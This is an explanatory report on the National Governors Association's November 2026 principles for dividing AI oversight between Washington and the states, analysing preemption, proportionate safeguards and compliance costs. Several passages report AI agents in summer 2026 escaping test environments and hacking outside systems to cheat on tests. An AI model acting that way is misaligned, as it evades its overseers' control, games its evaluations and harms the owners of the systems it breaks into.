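# The National Governors Association's November 2026 Proposal for Dividing AI Oversight Between Washington and the States

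## What the governors issued and what led to it

On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association (NGA), which represents the governors of the US states and territories, published a set of principles for governing artificial intelligence. A bipartisan group of its members, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, wrote them. The governors want the federal government to handle the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states keep the power to protect consumers, workers and children and to govern how people and organisations use the technology. They also want independent safety reviews of the most advanced AI models.

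The governors addressed their principles to one another and to Congress. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the press release that came with the principles, gives their purposes as helping states build a shared national approach, making state frameworks more consistent with one another, and informing "the incoming Congress", which takes office in January 2027, as it develops an AI framework. The governors accept that there will be a national framework, meaning a federal statute with AI rules for the whole country, and want it to respect federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states.

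### The National Governors Association

Governors founded the National Governors Association in 1908, after a meeting with President Theodore Roosevelt about conservation. Its 55 members are the governors of the 50 states and of five territories and commonwealths. Much of its work is training newly elected governors and sharing policy ideas among states. It also lobbies, and describes its government relations staff as advocates for the governors' bipartisan priorities before federal agencies, Congress and the White House.

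*A Governor's Guide to NGA* (2013) describes how the National Governors Association balances its leadership between the parties. The chair alternates each year between the two major parties. The vice chair always comes from the other party and automatically becomes the next chair. The nine-member executive committee has four members from the chair's party and five from the other. The 2026–27 committee follows this pattern, with a Democratic chair, three other Democrats and five Republicans.

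The same guide describes the procedure for taking a formal position. Staff circulated a proposed policy to all governors at least 15 days before a meeting, a majority of the relevant standing committee had to approve it, then two thirds of the governors present at the closing session had to vote for it. Under a faster procedure called "interim policy", a committee could take a position on new legislation and leave the governors to review it at their next winter or summer meeting. The guide is thirteen years old and the procedure may have changed. Peck (2026), in *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service*, writes that the executive committee has general authority over all policy issues and primary jurisdiction over those involving federalism. The NGA credits the AI principles to the council, so the NGA's name on them is not evidence that all 55 governors agree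 with every line.

An NGA position binds nobody, so Congress and member governors can ignore it. Even a governor who supports it would need the state legislature to turn most of it into law, because a governor's executive orders mainly direct the state's own agencies. The association's influence comes from the letters, testimony and visits to federal officials that governors use to promote a position, and from the awkwardness for members of Congress of voting against a governor of their own party.

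### The council and its four leaders

Two Democrats and two Republicans lead the council. Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, became chair of the NGA on 1 August 2026. Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, is vice chair and next in line to be chair. Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, sit with them on the executive committee, which runs the association. The four governors make up nearly half of that committee.

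Before he became chair, Moore signed a 2024 executive order on AI, parts of which he now calls "antiquated". In September 2026 he published a framework for Maryland covering developers of advanced models, the surveillance of workers and the protection of children. The national principles also cover workers and children. During 2026 Stein and Phil Scott, the Republican governor of Vermont, worked on revising the NGA's Principles of Federalism, its standing policy on relations between the federal government and the states.

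Cox's position is the most delicate, because a president of his own party wants to override state AI laws. At a summit in Washington in February 2026, he defended states' right to regulate aspects of AI and emphasized the harm that new technologies do to minors, but he also supported the Trump administration's wish to unleash American AI, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). The council's name also uses the administration's own phrase, "American AI Dominance," which appears in a heading of the legislative framework that the White House issued in March 2026, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Presumably the name makes it easier for Republican governors to join a group that disagrees with the administration about state law.

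The council is separate from the NGA's working group on AI and employment. That group was assigned to produce a "roadmap" for sitting and incoming governors, also in November 2026, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*.

### Why a state can regulate AI, and how Congress can stop it

The US Constitution lists the powers of the federal government, and its Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or to the people. The National Governors Association's Principles of Federalism includes public health, safety, education, crime, contracts, torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and business regulation among the fields in which states make law. Lawyers call the general power behind such laws the police power. The principles define it, citing the Supreme Court's 1905 decision in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, as a state's power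 to protect public health and public safety within its territory.

A state needs no permission from Congress to make rules for AI. Utah can regulate a company that sells a chatbot to families there, and Maryland can regulate an employer that screens job applicants with software, just as they regulate other business conduct. Some states have gone further and regulated the developers themselves. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires AI companies to have outside auditors examine their safety plans every year and to disclose safety incidents to the state.

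Congress can also regulate AI, chiefly through its constitutional power over interstate commerce, and when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can find preemption implied in what Congress has enacted. *Policy Resolution 2017-01* (2017), from the Western Governors' Association, a regional counterpart of the NGA, says of implied preemption that even where Congress has not taken over a whole subject, state law gives way to the extent that it actually conflicts with federal law.

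If Congress barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, the Illinois audit law would remain on the books, but a developer could ask a court to declare it unenforceable and could then stop commissioning audits. Preemption alone would not replace the state law, so whether anyone still audited the developer would depend on whether Congress had required audits itself. This is why governors who favour a national framework still care a great deal about its wording.

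The other common term in the debate is "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions or drafting a contract, and other companies build products on top of it. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, laws often use the amount of computation that went into training, the process by which a model learns from data. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This is a convenient legal test because a developer can calculate the number before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it is an imperfect measure of capability, since a company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a very capable model and stay under the threshold.

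### From the failed moratorium to the midterms

By November 2026 Washington and the states had been arguing over who should regulate AI for about a year and a half. Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, an article critical of the governors, goes over the federal moves from December 2025 onwards. With the states' moves added, the main events were these:

- **May to July 2025.** The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.
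- **December 2025.** President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them.
- **March 2026.** The White House published its legislative framework and urged Congress to preempt state AI rules.
- **June 2026.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would preempt some state AI laws for three years.
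- **September 2026.** The governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders or took other steps to set standards for AI.
- **24 September 2026.** The attorneys general of 23 states wrote to congressional leaders to demand federal regulation.
- **3 November 2026.** Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the December 2025 order used lawsuits and funding against state AI laws. The administration needed Congress to override those laws as a class, and Congress had already refused once, almost unanimously.

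The September letter came from state attorneys general, not the governors. Attorneys general are the states' chief lawyers, and most are elected separately and answer to voters rather than to the governor. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa as signatories, although its list of states, with New York included, comes to 24. The signatories asked for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", federal oversight of safety testing, and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They were responding to recent incidents, including reports involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, spoke of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "breaking containment".

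The attorneys general wrote that they were already using state laws against the leading AI companies and that this was not enough to prevent disasters. They asked for more federal action, but their letter was not about preemption. The attorneys general of Maryland and North Carolina signed it, while those of Indiana and Utah did not. The governors of all four states would endorse a common position two months later.

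Governors were also acting individually in the same weeks, though not all on the same issue. Moore's September order set rules for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and he called on Maryland's legislature to repeal a tax exemption for them. Cox in Utah and Greg Abbott in Texas, both Republicans, also cracked down on data centre development. Pritzker had a new state law but argued that state laws were not enough. "You can't do this state by state," he said in a television interview on 20 September, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026), and he asked Congress to make federal rules a top priority. These positions are compatible, since a governor can use state law while Congress does nothing, and Congress can later copy it.

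The NGA revised its Principles of Federalism in September 2026 and named AI among the emerging areas of conflict between the federal government and the states. Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they’re getting serious about states’ rights* (2026) describes two other grievances: control of the National Guard, which raised alarm about state sovereignty in 2025, and a more recent attempt by Trump officials to make disaster aid depend on states moving away from electronic ballot counting. Stein's and Scott's states both joined a lawsuit over the disaster aid condition while the two governors were redrafting the policy.

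### Moore's announcement in October

Moore announced the governors' group on 1 October 2026, in an interview with the Associated Press after speaking at an innovation conference in Baltimore. He said that Braun would work with him on a framework and that other governors from both parties planned to take part. ABC News published the AP story as *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

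Moore criticized both Congress and the president. Congress had left Washington until after the elections without dealing with AI. President Trump had met AI executives at the White House that week, a gathering Moore called a "billionaire boys club", and had signed a voluntary accord with them that included internal and external reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry for "tremendous self-policing". Moore asked who in the room had argued for more transparency or firmer rules, and said nothing in the accord made the governors' work unnecessary.

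Some of this was campaigning. Moore was on the ballot in November, commentators regard him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028 (he has said he is not running), and he was attacking a Republican president five weeks before an election. Still, he did not claim that states could do Washington's work. He said the federal government has "a unique leadership role", and that in its absence "the governors cannot just sit on our hands". The Associated Press wrote that states had done more than the federal government so far, but that their power is limited over a technology that crosses every border. Fifty-two days later, the council proposed that Washington handle national risks and the states protect their residents, which follows fairly directly from that premise.

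### One Congress ending, another about to begin

The governors published their principles six weeks before the sitting Congress was due to end on 3 January 2027. A bill that has not passed both houses by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Obernolte was trying to get the Great American AI Act passed before that deadline. The bill grew out of the June draft, which included three years of preemption. On the day the principles came out, he said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI bill before the end of the year. Charles reports that major parts of the Act had cleared committee and were awaiting action on the House floor.

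If such a bill had become law in those weeks, it would have reached the states before the Congress the governors were addressing had met. A new majority that disliked it would then have needed the president's signature to change it, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. That may be why the four leaders made a joint television appearance in addition to issuing the written principles. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *'Humans must stay in control'*, that they had urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards.

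If the bill lapsed, the governors would be dealing with a Democratic Congress. Democrats were to take control of both houses in January after a campaign in which AI was a newly prominent issue, the law firm WilmerHale noted in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026). Moore credited an "AI earthquake" with helping his party make gains and said that Congress should treat AI oversight as an "emergency" in the first 100 hours of Democratic control, according to Curi (2026), in *"The Axios Show": Maryland Gov. Wes Moore's battle plan for "AI earthquake"*.

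The election made federal regulation of AI more likely, but it is much less clear that it reduced the chance of preemption. Trahan, who released the June draft with Obernolte, is a Democrat, and so is Pritzker, who wants the matter settled nationally. A Democratic Congress could write strong rules for AI companies and still bar states from adding their own. President Trump, who has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", would also have to sign the bill, and the obvious thing for him to ask for in return is that it override state laws.

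It is also unclear whether governors will hold to their position when power in Washington changes hands. John Dinan, a political scientist at Wake Forest University who advised the NGA on its federalism policy, told Stateline that both parties have used federalism opportunistically, depending on who held national power, though he saw strong agreement between them now. Cox made a similar point about his own party, saying the truer test comes when a governor's party controls Washington. He and Braun met that test in November 2026 by leading the council while a Republican president was pressing for preemption. Moore and Stein, both Democrats, will begin to face it in January, at least with respect to Congress.

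Many of the governors who will have to decide what to do with the principles had not yet taken office when the NGA published them. The week before, 19 governors-elect met with 14 governors in Park City, Utah, for two days of budget sessions and briefings, according to the National Governors Association's *ICYMI* (2026). The governors-elect take office in 2027, and the council's advice on making state AI rules more consistent is also addressed to them.

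## What the six principles say

The NGA issued the principles as a separate document alongside its press release of 22 November. Press coverage mostly paraphrases them. Stanciuc summarises all six, and Charles quotes two short passages. The table follows Stanciuc's order. Neither writer reports definitions for the terms in the last column.

| Principle | Whom it addresses | Terms with no reported definition |
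|---|---|---|
| Washington handles national and international risks as companies develop AI; states protect people and govern its use | Congress and the states | National risk, development, use |
| Policy should advance innovation and protect the public | Federal and state governments | Innovation, public faith |
| Workers facing disruption should get help | Presumably both | Disruption |
| Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, with regular reviews | Presumably both | Credible, evidence-based, regular |
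| Federal and state rules should avoid duplication and conflict | Federal and state governments | Duplication, conflict |
| Rules should not favour larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market | Federal and state governments | Larger, favour |

The document also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for reports of serious incidents. Stanciuc mentions these after the six principles, so it is unclear which principle, if any, they belong to.

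### The document's status

The four governors who lead the council presented the principles. In the National Governors Association's press release, Moore said that "governors from across the country agree" that AI poses both opportunities and risks, which is a much weaker claim than that they agree on six principles. Neither Stanciuc nor Charles mentions a vote of the full membership. The timing makes one unlikely, because under the 2013 procedure governors voted at a meeting, and the principles came out on a Sunday in November, between the regular summer and winter meetings.

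The press release calls the contents "policy recommendations", which is fair because a member of Congress who accepted all six would still have to choose an agency, set penalties and decide which companies the law covered.

The recommendations to Congress are more specific than those to the states. According to Charles, the document urges the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation, and warns that governors will judge any attempt to preempt state law against the NGA's Principles of Federalism. It asks states mainly to make their frameworks more consistent with one another. A governor could follow that advice in January without waiting for Washington, but the coverage mentions no model bill for states to copy.

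### Innovation together with public protection

Charles quotes this principle as "Advance innovation AND protect the public". Cox's version was "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." Hardly anyone would object to either, but the principle, as reported, gives no order of priority for a rule that slows a product down to make it safer.

Governors were slow to reach even this position. Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* (2025) reported that state lawmakers were pressing for AI rules while the governors of California, New York, Connecticut and Colorado held back. Those governors thought regulation was not worth the risk to innovation unless lawmakers could show that existing laws failed to cover a harm. At the end of 2025, after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, five associations of state and local officials responded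 in the *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. The national associations of state legislatures and of mayors signed it, but the NGA did not.

The principles do give a reason to think that innovation and protection go together. They say the United States will lose the "AI technological race" if the public doubts that AI will benefit people or "does not have faith in its safety". That would make public trust necessary for winning, though it may not be enough. The argument supports the governors' policy only if it is also true that safety rules reduce distrust and that distrust slows American AI more than the rules would.

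Distrust of AI is widespread, at least about jobs. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 71 percent of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Among those under 30, the figure was 73 percent, up from 61 percent two years before. A safety review of a model would not change these people's minds about jobs. Their answers bear on the second half of the governors' sentence, about whether AI will benefit people, so they support the principle on helping workers at least as much as the one on safety.

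Distrust can most clearly slow the industry by limiting its access to land and electricity. Developers need data centres, which usually require permits from officials who answer to local voters. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, lists growing public resistance to data centres among the events of summer 2026. The Associated Press described Trump as one of the few prominent leaders who still promote them. Such opposition can delay construction, but when it arises from electricity bills or water use, more trust in AI's safety would not remove it.

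Distrust has had no obvious effect on the development of the models. At the end of November, after months of public alarm, Wray (2026) described the race as moving "at extraordinary speed" in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*. A company with investors, chips and power can train a more capable model whatever the public thinks. The importance of public opinion therefore depends on what the governors mean by winning. It matters little in the short run if they mean building the most capable model, but a great deal if they mean getting AI into wide use in hospitals, schools and firms, because patients, parents and employees can refuse it.

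Trump makes the opposite argument. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports his warning that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge. He and the governors could both be right about what slows work, since a safety review takes time and a public backlash can also stop it. The important question is which delay is longer, and nobody has good figures for either. A month's review before each release is a small, regular delay, while a serious accident might lead legislators to halt much more than one release.

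Fauchet worries instead that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, which is a reason to prefer binding rules to company promises. But he applies the same reasoning to countries, writing that if the United States adopts guardrails and China does not, the effort is "symbolic at best". If he is right, the governors' rules could earn the public's trust at home and still let the country fall behind.

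The claim that regulation produces trust rests more on argument than on measurement. A September 2026 coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), accuses leading AI companies of having "broken the public trust time and again" and complains that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the companies' unreleased models can do. Nguyen's article likewise calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight, with voluntary commitments as only a start. Both make a reasonable case that outside checks would make the companies more trustworthy, but people might not notice the checks or change their opinion. Surveys in Illinois before and after its audit law takes effect would be a fair test of whether they do.

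Some weak evidence also suggests that state rules do not drive investment away. Government Technology's article on a Council of State Governments report cites Amazon's investment in Pennsylvania AI infrastructure and California's workforce training partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. Experts in the report argue that varied state laws do not hinder such partnerships and may even enable them. California still attracts AI companies despite its law on frontier developers, but most of the industry was there before the law. The article says that states are advancing their use of AI "whether in spite of or because of" their policies, so this evidence does not show whether the policies help or hinder.

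The evidence supports the governors' claim that public distrust can obstruct parts of the American AI industry, especially data centres. Their stronger claim, that the country will lose the AI race without the public's trust, goes well beyond the evidence.

### Safeguards matched to credible risks

Under the principle on safeguards, a safeguard's burden should be proportional to the likelihood and size of the harm it prevents. This is fairly easy to apply to common harms. A state can count complaints about fraud by chatbot, add up the losses and compare them with the cost of a rule. The principle is much harder to apply to harms that have not happened yet, which include the worst harms in the AI debate.

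In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs developers $50 million a year and would prevent an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The safeguard breaks even if the accident has a yearly probability of 0.05 percent, because 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million. If the true probability is 0.5 percent, the expected damage is $500 million a year, ten times what the safeguard costs. Even at that probability, the chance of ten years without an accident is 0.995<sup>10</sup>, or about 95 percent, so Congress could learn almost nothing from an accident-free decade about whether the safeguard was worth having.

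Evidence about rare accidents therefore has to come from other sources. According to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance*, a report by experts advising California on frontier models recommends drawing on historical case studies, modelling and simulations rather than waiting for observed harms. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the same group's proposals, approves of "weighing evidence rather than theory". A simulation of how an AI system might help someone make a weapon could count as either evidence or theory. Readers of the governors' principle will disagree about this too until someone defines "evidence-based".

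People who want very light regulation use the same vocabulary. The National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance* calls for a "flexible, evidence-based approach" and "proportionate" rules. This shared vocabulary probably made it easier for two Republicans and two Democrats to agree on the wording, but it also means the wording will resolve few of their disagreements.

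Incident counts are one available kind of evidence. Wray cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which recorded 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Wider use of AI or better reporting may explain some of that rise, and a count does not measure how serious the incidents were. *Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining incident tracking with horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new risks. Horizon-scanning helps because incident data describes the systems people used last year.

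Near misses are better evidence for large risks. Nguyen's article describes reports, all from a ten-week period in summer 2026, of AI agents breaking out of the closed environments where developers were testing them and hacking outside systems to cheat on the tests. ARI's letter says that summer's incidents make it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are strong evidence for a narrower claim, that containment can fail and that an agent will sometimes break into a computer system when this helps with its task. Predicting a catastrophe from them requires further assumptions about how capable later models will be and whether developers will have fixed the problem by then. Still, legislators now have evidence from actual incidents, and not only theory, that AI systems can escape human control.

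Companies hold much of the best evidence. Wray notes that developers report results on capability far more often than results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as safety and fairness. In its letter, ARI complains that companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If safeguards must wait for evidence and developers decide how much evidence to release, developers have some control over how strictly the government regulates them. The outside reviews and incident reports that the governors call for would reduce that control, which is a good reason to consider them together with the principle on proportionality.

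Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* also warns that conclusive evidence of harm may emerge too slowly for regulation to limit the damage. It suggests that governors also use quicker tools, such as executive orders and agency guidance, which companies watch closely. These tools are also easier to withdraw if the evidence does not show harm.

California is a hard case. On 18 November, four days before the NGA published its principles, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state law on advanced AI. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which is based on material from Newsom's office, lists mandatory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards, emergency power to shut down dangerous models, and limits on "the most alarming forms of AI development". The limits include a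 ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

Even someone sceptical of the risk would probably agree that the shutdown power passes the governors' test. It places little burden on developers until an official uses it, and the official would have to point to a particular model and a particular danger at that time. Most of the argument would be about how strong the grounds for a shutdown have to be. The ban, by contrast, would burden developers from the first day, and the burden could be very large, since the ban would rule out a promising way of making better models. The harm it is meant to prevent has not happened, so only someone who accepts modelling and near misses as evidence could call it proportionate. The four governors might well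 split on it. The ban also regulates how companies develop AI, which the governors' own division of roles would mostly leave to Washington.

The coverage gives no interval for the regular reviews. Fauchet thinks any standard for AI capabilities will need revisiting within a year or two, which is faster than many legislatures revise laws. A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would force a review, but it could also let a useful safeguard lapse because the legislature was busy. Leaving reviews to state agencies would require staff they may not have. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports on a NASCIO study which found that states are rapidly creating AI leadership roles but that many of these lack staff, funding and authority.

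### Large companies and new entrants

The last two principles concern the cost of compliance. One is that federal and state governments should avoid duplication and conflict, which matters to any company selling in many states. The other is that they should not favour larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market. The two are connected, as the Cicero Institute's *Guiding Principles for State AI Policy* argues when it objects to state codes that entrepreneurs would have to navigate one by one. But a single national rule can also favour large companies if complying with it costs every company the same amount.

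Suppose that a law requires every developer to commission an annual audit and keep safety records, and that this costs $2 million a year whatever the size of the company. Suppose also that a large and a small developer each make a profit of 10 percent of revenue before the law takes effect. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
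| Profit before the law | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Compliance cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02 percent | 10 percent |
| Profit after the law | $998 million | Nothing |

The law treats the two developers identically, but it favours the larger one because the small developer cannot easily pass the cost on. The small developer would have to raise its prices by 10 percent, while its large competitor could cover the same cost by raising prices by 0.02 percent. A company that has not yet entered the market is even worse off, because it has to find the $2 million before it has any customers.

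The usual remedy is a size threshold. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $100 million, the small developer in the table recovers its profit and the large one is unaffected. But the problem shifts to companies near the threshold. A company with $99 million of revenue earns a profit of $9.9 million. At $101 million it earns $10.1 million, pays $2 million for compliance and keeps $8.1 million. Its revenue has to reach $119 million before it keeps $9.9 million again. Some companies will put off growing and others will sell themselves to a larger competitor, which is the opposite of what the principle is meant to achieve.

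Phasing the duties in would avoid this. If the compliance cost rose evenly from nothing at $100 million of revenue to $2 million at $200 million, each extra dollar of revenue would add ten cents of profit before compliance costs and two cents of compliance cost, so growth would always increase profit. A legislature could also fund small companies' audits or require less of those companies.

A more serious objection to revenue thresholds is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with few customers could train a model capable of serious harm, and a developer that gives its model away might have no revenue. A revenue-based exemption would cover both. A threshold based on training computation, like California's, is more directly related to the risk, and it spares most small companies because they cannot afford training runs of that size. But it would also apply to a start-up that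 had raised enough money for one very large run and had no income to pay for the audit.

As Stanciuc reports it, the principle is that rules should not favour larger companies. Nothing in her account forbids favouring smaller ones, so exempting them is compatible with it. Exemptions can still conflict with proportionality, which requires the same safeguards for a dangerous model whoever built it. The coverage does not report which principle should take priority. Exempting a company from paperwork but not from the safety standard would partly satisfy both, at least where the paperwork is the expensive part.

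The governors have reason to worry about who writes the rules. *California Reframes AI Regulations* refers to intense lobbying for laws that would favor particular large companies or block competition from open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. A large developer that asks for regulation may sincerely want safety and may also welcome a cost that its smaller rivals cannot afford. One way to judge such a request is by whom the proposed rule would bind first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior, according to Fauchet. Such a limit would restrain the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, whereas an audit that every developer must buy hurts the smallest developers most.

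## The line between developing AI and using it

The principle on the division of roles matters most to Congress, because it determines which rules each level of government may make. According to Stanciuc, Washington would deal with the national and international risks that arise while companies develop AI. States would stay free to protect people and to regulate how people and organisations use AI "within their own responsibilities".

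### Two tests in one principle

The principle divides oversight by the scope of the harm and by whether a model is being developed or used. Washington takes national and international risks, and states take local ones. Washington also takes development, which means building, training and testing a model, while states take use, which means putting it to work in a product, workplace or public service. The two tests often give the same answer, but the principle doesn't cover the cases where they differ, which are local risks from development and national or international risks from use.

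| | Harm arises in development | Harm arises in use |
|---|---|---|
| National or international harm | Washington. Example: a model under test breaks into computers in other states | Not assigned. Example: a gang uses a finished model to attack power companies |
| Local harm | Not assigned. Example: a company trains a chatbot to keep children talking | States. Example: a landlord screens tenants with AI |

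The combinations that the proposal leaves unassigned are common. For example, criminals use finished models to attack power companies, and much of a chatbot's effect on a child depends on how a company trained it.

Congress could fill the gaps by letting one test override the other. If the scope test took priority, Washington could act against the gang and a state could regulate how the company trains its chatbot. If the stage test took priority, Washington would regulate the chatbot's training and the states would have to deal with the gang, which would be undesirable because federal police already investigate computer crime across state lines.

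The reported wording gives some support to dividing authority by scope rather than by stage. It puts states' power to "protect people" before their power to govern use, and doesn't limit the power to protect people to any stage. The federal subjects that Charles lists (national security, infrastructure and international cooperation) are not stages either. In February, according to Nextgov, Cox supported state regulation of aspects of both development and deployment, so at least one of the council's four leaders has recently rejected a strict stage test.

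The stage test has more support in Washington. A 2024 Lawfare article already separated state bills on developing models from bills on using them. The House draft of the Great American AI Act draws a similar line. So does the White House framework of March 2026, which would leave consumer protection, fraud and child safety to the states, according to *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*. A member of Congress could therefore cite the governors to support a line that some governors may not want.

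### Where development ends

After training a model and before customers use it, a company may add instructions and filters, build the model into a chatbot and offer the chatbot to the public. Engineers usually call the release of a model or product "deployment". The governors' division, as reported, has no separate category for deployment.

The House draft defines development as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment" (quoted in Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). That includes choosing the aims of training, training the model, fine-tuning it (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate everything from deployment onwards.

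A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that he overlooked the word "model" in that definition. A model is the set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, while people build at least hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, and probably millions. State laws often call the builders of both "developers". A state law about developers of hiring software could therefore count as a law about deployment under the House draft.

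The reply seems right about the House draft, which attaches the word "model" to every kind of development it lists. But the governors' principle, as Stanciuc reports it, refers to companies developing "AI", which could include anyone who builds a product on someone else's model. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a Truth on the Market survey of state AI bills, found that roughly three quarters of them focus on downstream uses, not on how developers design or train models. The states would therefore keep most of what they are trying to do if "development" means only model development, but they could lose a good part of it if the term covers whole products.

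### What makes a risk national

A risk is national in scope if no state can adequately control it by regulating conduct within its borders, or if it threatens something the federal government is already responsible for, such as defence. This definition follows a rule of thumb in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). Bullock writes that the states' case is strongest on purely local questions of health, safety and welfare, and Washington's on interstate commerce and federal concerns such as national security.

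States can handle some harms on their own even when those harms occur nationwide. If employers in all 50 states use biased hiring software, each state can deal with its own employers. A stolen model that anyone can run from anywhere is different, because a strict law in Maryland would not protect Maryland from a user in Nevada or abroad.

Two sets of events in 2026 meet the definition. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and other cyber work. According to Bullock, on 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but he objects that officials apparently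 had to improvise with legal powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process.

The risk was national, since a user could attack computers in any state and states do not control exports. But the order restricted access to a finished model, so a strict stage test would have treated the federal government's response as a matter for the states.

The AI agents that hacked outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 fit the principle better. Testing is part of development, and a state has little power over a test that a company runs somewhere else, so both criteria assign that risk to Washington. Still, a state whose businesses had been hacked would want to know what happened, and might want to sue.

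### Five hard cases

The table sorts five possible state actions by each test. It uses the House draft's definition of development.

| State action | By scope | By stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans | Washington | Washington, except for a company's use of its own models |
| Requiring age checks in a chatbot | States | States, if deployment counts as use |
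| Requiring a bias audit of a hiring tool | States | States for the audit, no clear answer for the repair |
| Regulating an open-weight model that a hospital retrains | States | Washington for the retraining, states for the treatment of patients |
| Hearing a lawsuit against a developer for harm done by a user | Depends on the harm | No clear answer |

Safety plans set out how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, and a few states already require them. The harms are national and most of the work comes before release, so dividing oversight by the reach of the harm gives nearly the same result as dividing it between development and use. The exception is a company's use of its own unreleased models, for instance to write software. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the plans in the House draft, which closely track those in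 state law, must also cover this internal use. It counts as use in the ordinary sense, but it happens inside the developer and often helps develop the next model.

Neither test settles what a state may do when Congress has not passed such a rule. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) suggests that California's governor thinks states need not wait before setting mandatory safety standards. His plan is compatible with the division of roles if that division applies only after Washington has acted. If the division already applies, no one is setting the standards it leaves to Washington.

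An age check protects children in the state that requires it, and a company can add one without changing the model. *A Missing Word* lists account settings, filters, parental controls and procedures for users in crisis among the tools available to a chatbot's operator, which may not have trained the model. The operator is hard to classify under the stage test because it is neither developing a model nor, in the ordinary sense, using one. The scope test has a smaller problem, because a company that cannot reliably tell where its users are may apply one state's age check to everyone, giving a local rule national effects.

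A related state rule, requiring that a chatbot never encourage a child to self-harm, would be much harder to classify as regulating development or use. A filter might catch most such messages, but if only retraining would reduce them enough, the state would in effect be regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the line to be harder to draw for such chatbot laws.

Suppose an employer's hiring software invites 60 of 200 male applicants to interview (30 percent) and 36 of 200 female applicants (18 percent). Women's rate is 60 percent of men's. An auditor can find this gap in the employer's records, so the states are responsible for the audit under both tests. The gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, and explaining it may require records of how the vendor built the tool. The employer can stop using the software but can't retrain the model without access to it.

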